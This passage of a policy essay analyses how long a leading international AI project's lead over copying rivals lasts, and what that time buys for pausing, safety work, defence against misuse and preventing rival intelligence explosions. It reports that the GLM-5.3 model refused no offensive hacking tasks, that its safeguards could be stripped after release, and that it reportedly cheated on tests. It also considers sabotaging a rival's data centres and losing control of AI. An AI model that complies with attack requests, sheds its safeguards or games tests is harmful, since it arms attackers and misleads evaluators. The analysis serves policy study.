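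Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping. At half speed, a lead of 6.5 months lasts for 13. The project gives up the same amount of progress in the end, but its safety researchers have twice as long to find problems. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a slowdown of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they aren't certain that its benefits outweigh its downsides. If automated AI research passed a level likely to pose severe risks, governments would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They would also extend the American lead over China to allow more time for managing the risks.

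Ordinary precautions would shorten the lead far less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that American safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, as the essay assumes, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

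### If the follower has to slow down too

Subtracting months from the lead assumes that the follower keeps its usual pace after the leader has stopped. A follower that relies on copying can't keep that pace, because the leader is no longer producing new models to copy.

A follower that is 6.5 months behind with copying, and would be 13 months behind without it, matches the project's last released model after 6.5 months. To go further it has to do its own research, which on the simplest assumption takes until the thirteenth month. The project could therefore pause for a year without being overtaken, although it would no longer be ahead for the second half of that year. If it withheld its last model from outsiders until the pause was over, it would stay ahead for all 13 months.

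This calculation is probably too favourable to the project. A good copy gives the follower a better base model to start from, and may also help with the research. Nobody has yet observed how fast followers improve when all the leaders stop. Z.AI's next flagship was delayed after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, which suggests that at least one follower would slow down for a while.

If followers do slow down, access has an advantage that the objection overlooks. A state that the project shuts out has to build up its own research, which continues during a pause. A state that makes most of its progress by copying is closer behind but less able to go on alone. The project might prefer a rival that copies if it expected to pause often, and one with its own research if it never meant to pause.

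### How long a safety plan needs

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time political support would provide for making AI systems safe. Misalignment here means that a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

| Plan | Time available | Where the time comes from | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Strong international cooperation | Extensive safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities |
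| B | 1 to 3 years | Action by the US government | Focused safety work |
| C | 2 to 9 months | The leading company's own lead | Safety work, then a quick and possibly "janky" handover to AI systems |

In plan D hardly anyone in authority cooperates, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

Most estimates now put China's developers four to nine months behind. A project with followers that close would be in the position of plan C, with no more time than a single company despite its treaty and nine founding governments. The lag of 15 to 35 months calculated for an outsider that copies but obeys a compute threshold would mostly fall within plan B. No estimate of the lag comes near ten years. Plan A depends on rivals slowing down too, and MAGIC would need the same to stop work for as long as safety requires.

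A lead of months is therefore enough for some safety work but not for the most cautious plans. It is less clear whether a project would use its lead this way. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better.

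Qian thinks fear of China influences the answer more than measurements do. People who see that Chinese models trail can still worry about China's other strengths, but she argues that several of these would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips, and a pause in American research wouldn't supply them. If the project's members thought like the people she met, they might keep extending the lead and never use it to pause. Copying would then take away an option they were unlikely to use.

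A mutual agreement would let the project slow down without using up its lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposes a verified deal between the United States and China, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. It would also require total transparency about research. Such transparency would be reckless for a project whose safety depended on staying ahead, but it makes more sense when everyone has agreed to the same pace. The main difficulty would then be verifying the deal rather than protecting the lead.

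### Preparing for misuse

The leader can stay ahead indefinitely even as everyone else, including criminals and terrorists, gets a dangerous ability that it had first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect makes any given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets each developer get more from the same budget, so those who spend most still reach new levels first.

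A monopoly on frontier training would delay the spread of AI abilities but not end it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on the spread of a particular AI ability would become similarly invasive and still fail.

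Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between learning what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when they can do it. For cyberattacks, governments could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, get the best models built into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

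The buffer can be longer than the follower's lag, which runs from when the leader has the ability to when the first follower catches up. The buffer can start earlier, once tests make it clear that the ability is coming, and it lasts until attackers get hold of a capable model. Suppose a warning comes three months before the project finishes a model, and a follower seven months behind keeps its own model on its own computers for four months after catching up. Defenders then have 14 months to prepare. They have only seven if nobody sees the ability coming and the follower publishes its weights at once.

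Toner therefore recommends better forecasting and limited delays in making new abilities widely available. This is one reason to run safety tests inside the project even if the results don't lead it to pause.

How much a lead of months is worth depends on how long the defence takes. A software company can often fix a known flaw in days, but a hospital may run old equipment for years. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders can use their better models to find flaws before attackers with weaker ones do. Even when further improvements to models make little practical difference, a leader may still be able to run many more copies. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Because a longer lead doesn't necessarily produce a defence there, they want governments to act early to restrict the ability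 to design such agents.

Even so, restrictions get harder to maintain as more developers become capable. For this reason, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for also working on adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an ability at any given level of spread. Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. She wouldn't much like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of AI systems.

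### The case of GLM-5.3

The spread of hacking ability in 2026 gives some idea of how long a buffer lasts. On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

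The model had improved quickly. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and all the gains came from post-training. Its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability developed faster than it expected, which makes it harder to rely on forecasts to start the buffer early.

Estimates of how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models depend on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. A model with nearly the same score as Mythos Preview thus became available for anyone to download about six months after Anthropic's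 staff first used Mythos Preview in late February, and less than five months after its launch in April.

The gap is wider on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks that required it to plan and carry out several dependent steps. It completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, though in separate evaluations that may not have been equally hard.

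Memory also complicates the results. In another Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, and about 80% of the successful runs they examined drew on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too. A model that relies on memory may be much less useful to an attacker with an unfamiliar program, so success on such tests doesn't prove that the buffer for discovering new flaws has run out. But Kumari also reports that researchers using GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack.

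The American government's assessment of GLM-5.2 supports an interval of months. CAISI (2026) judged the model similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Soon afterwards, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws. The four-month interval on cyber ability is at the short end of the range AISI found.

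American agencies list Z.ai among the companies that distil American models, but nobody outside Z.ai can tell how much of GLM-5.3's cyber ability came from distillation. The buffer runs out at the same time whether Z.ai copied that ability or developed it itself.

### Why a copy may refuse less

In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 didn't refuse a single offensive task, even though it was the version Z.ai had officially released. Copies of the project's models might have similarly weak safeguards.

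Some of a model's safeguards operate outside it. The project might check customers' identities, screen their requests and close the accounts of those who appeared to be planning an attack. A student model trained on the project's answers would have none of these protections unless its owner set up a comparable system. The student also picks up little of the teacher's safety training, as the Frontier Model Forum has warned, partly because copiers look for useful answers and have no reason to collect refusals.

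Publishing the weights weakens any remaining safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted prompts meant to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can still get past its safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed this for GLM-5.3 by altering the model so that it refused less often but could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in warning about open ones, but CAISI has made the same general point.

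A follower that keeps its copy on guarded computers poses much less risk of misuse than one that publishes it, even if both are seven months behind. An agreement that allowed some copying but banned publishing dangerous models might protect more of the buffer than one that focused on copying and failed to stop it.

Refusing access could also waste the buffer, because only the project's members could use its best model to find flaws in their software. A hospital in an excluded state would not learn of its software's weaknesses until attackers had a similar model. The project could reduce this risk by offering a service that checks a customer's programs and returns a list of repairs. Such a list would provide some useful training material, but far less than free use of the model would.

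### When progress speeds up

A third purpose is to prevent a rival from starting an intelligence explosion of its own. Here the same lag in months can represent a small or an enormous difference in ability, depending on how quickly the models improve. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every *T* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead can complete tasks longer than the follower's by a factor of

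2^(L / T)

scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months for software engineering, while Fist and colleagues give seven. A doubling time of two months is hypothetical, to show what faster progress would mean.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
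| 13 months | 3.6 times | 9.5 times | 91 times |

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader, and the length of the tasks each one's models can handle doubles every four months. The leader's models can then handle tasks 3.4 times as long as the follower's. Once the leader's models do enough AI research to halve its doubling time, that ratio grows to 11 over the next seven months. The follower then reaches the same point and speeds up too. It is still seven months behind, but the leader's models now handle tasks 11 times as long as its own.

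MacAskill considers what governments would do if they expected much faster change, such as a 100,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms within a year. At a steady rate, seven months of that would multiply efficiency by more than 800. He thinks it more likely that American leaders won't expect anything like this.

Astral Codex Ten makes the same distinction about China's strategy. According to the essay, China's leaders are content to be a year or two behind on models because they expect to do better at using AI in factories, robots and drones. This strategy makes sense if AI improves steadily. But if American models reach superintelligence while China's are still approaching it, China's advantage in robots would matter much less.

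These factors aren't ratios of power, since a model that can complete tasks eleven times as long isn't necessarily eleven times as useful to an army or a laboratory. The follower may also progress at a different pace from the leader. If automated research needs a lot of computing power, a follower with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so its lag in months would grow as well.

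But the leader's larger advantage doesn't by itself keep the follower from reaching the dangerous point. In the example, the follower gets there seven months after the leader, however far ahead the leader has gone by then. If the danger is that an intelligence explosion escapes its developers' control, the world faces that danger twice, and the second developer may be less careful. If the leader had paused at the threshold, the follower would have reached the dangerous point first, unless it needed new releases to get that far.

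A lead of months serves this purpose only if the leader uses the time. The leader might learn how to automate research safely and give the method to the follower, which could happen through the same access that allows copying. It might instead use the evidence it had gathered to persuade the follower to stop, or use its more capable AI to force it to stop, perhaps by sabotaging the follower's data centres. Force would work best with the longest possible lead, and it would also give whoever controlled the project a great deal of power over everyone else.

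The premise is therefore strongest for a monopoly that aims to keep self-accelerating AI research from everyone else permanently. A follower would defeat that aim whether it was months or years behind. Any finite lead eventually runs out, so the project would need an enforceable limit on what others may build, or an agreement like Kokotajlo's.

### When outsiders want a short lag

MacAskill's other main reason for an international project is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. He thinks most of the gains come from combining a monopoly with limits on the leading country's power. A close follower might help here, since it could resist a government that tried to take control of the project.

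The note for Forethought relies mainly on checks inside the project, such as the supermajority needed for major decisions. Half the data centres would be on American territory, and MacAskill gives the example of the United States seizing all of them once AGI exists. The other founders could respond by using their kill switches. If the encryption proved technically feasible, nobody could reassemble the divided weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

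Outsiders have none of these controls. If the checks failed, a state that had copied the project's models would have some ability to defend itself, while one that had kept its promise not to copy them might have very little. A short lag could also make the project's members less tempted to seize power, and make excluded states less likely to attack its data centres out of fear of falling hopelessly behind.

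There are good reasons to doubt that a follower would provide much protection. If models improve fast enough, seven months amounts to an elevenfold difference. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can bring outsized benefits, and the same could be true of a military contest. They also describe how a leader that has lost its technical advantage can keep its position by tying customers to its products or using early profits to grow, neither of which a copy of its model would undo.

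Not every follower would be a welcome check on the project, either. MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies, partly because its members would demand limits on one another. The most likely follower today, though, is China, and a second superintelligence under an authoritarian government could replace one danger with another. It would also bring back the race that the monopoly was meant to prevent.

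MacAskill's two aims are hard to satisfy with the same lead. If the project is far enough ahead to pause for a year, anyone who seized it would also be about a year ahead of the nearest rival. He proposes votes, kill switches and divided weights to make such a long lead acceptable. A state with API access but no vote on major decisions would have to trust those safeguards from outside. If it didn't, it would have a defensive reason to copy the models.
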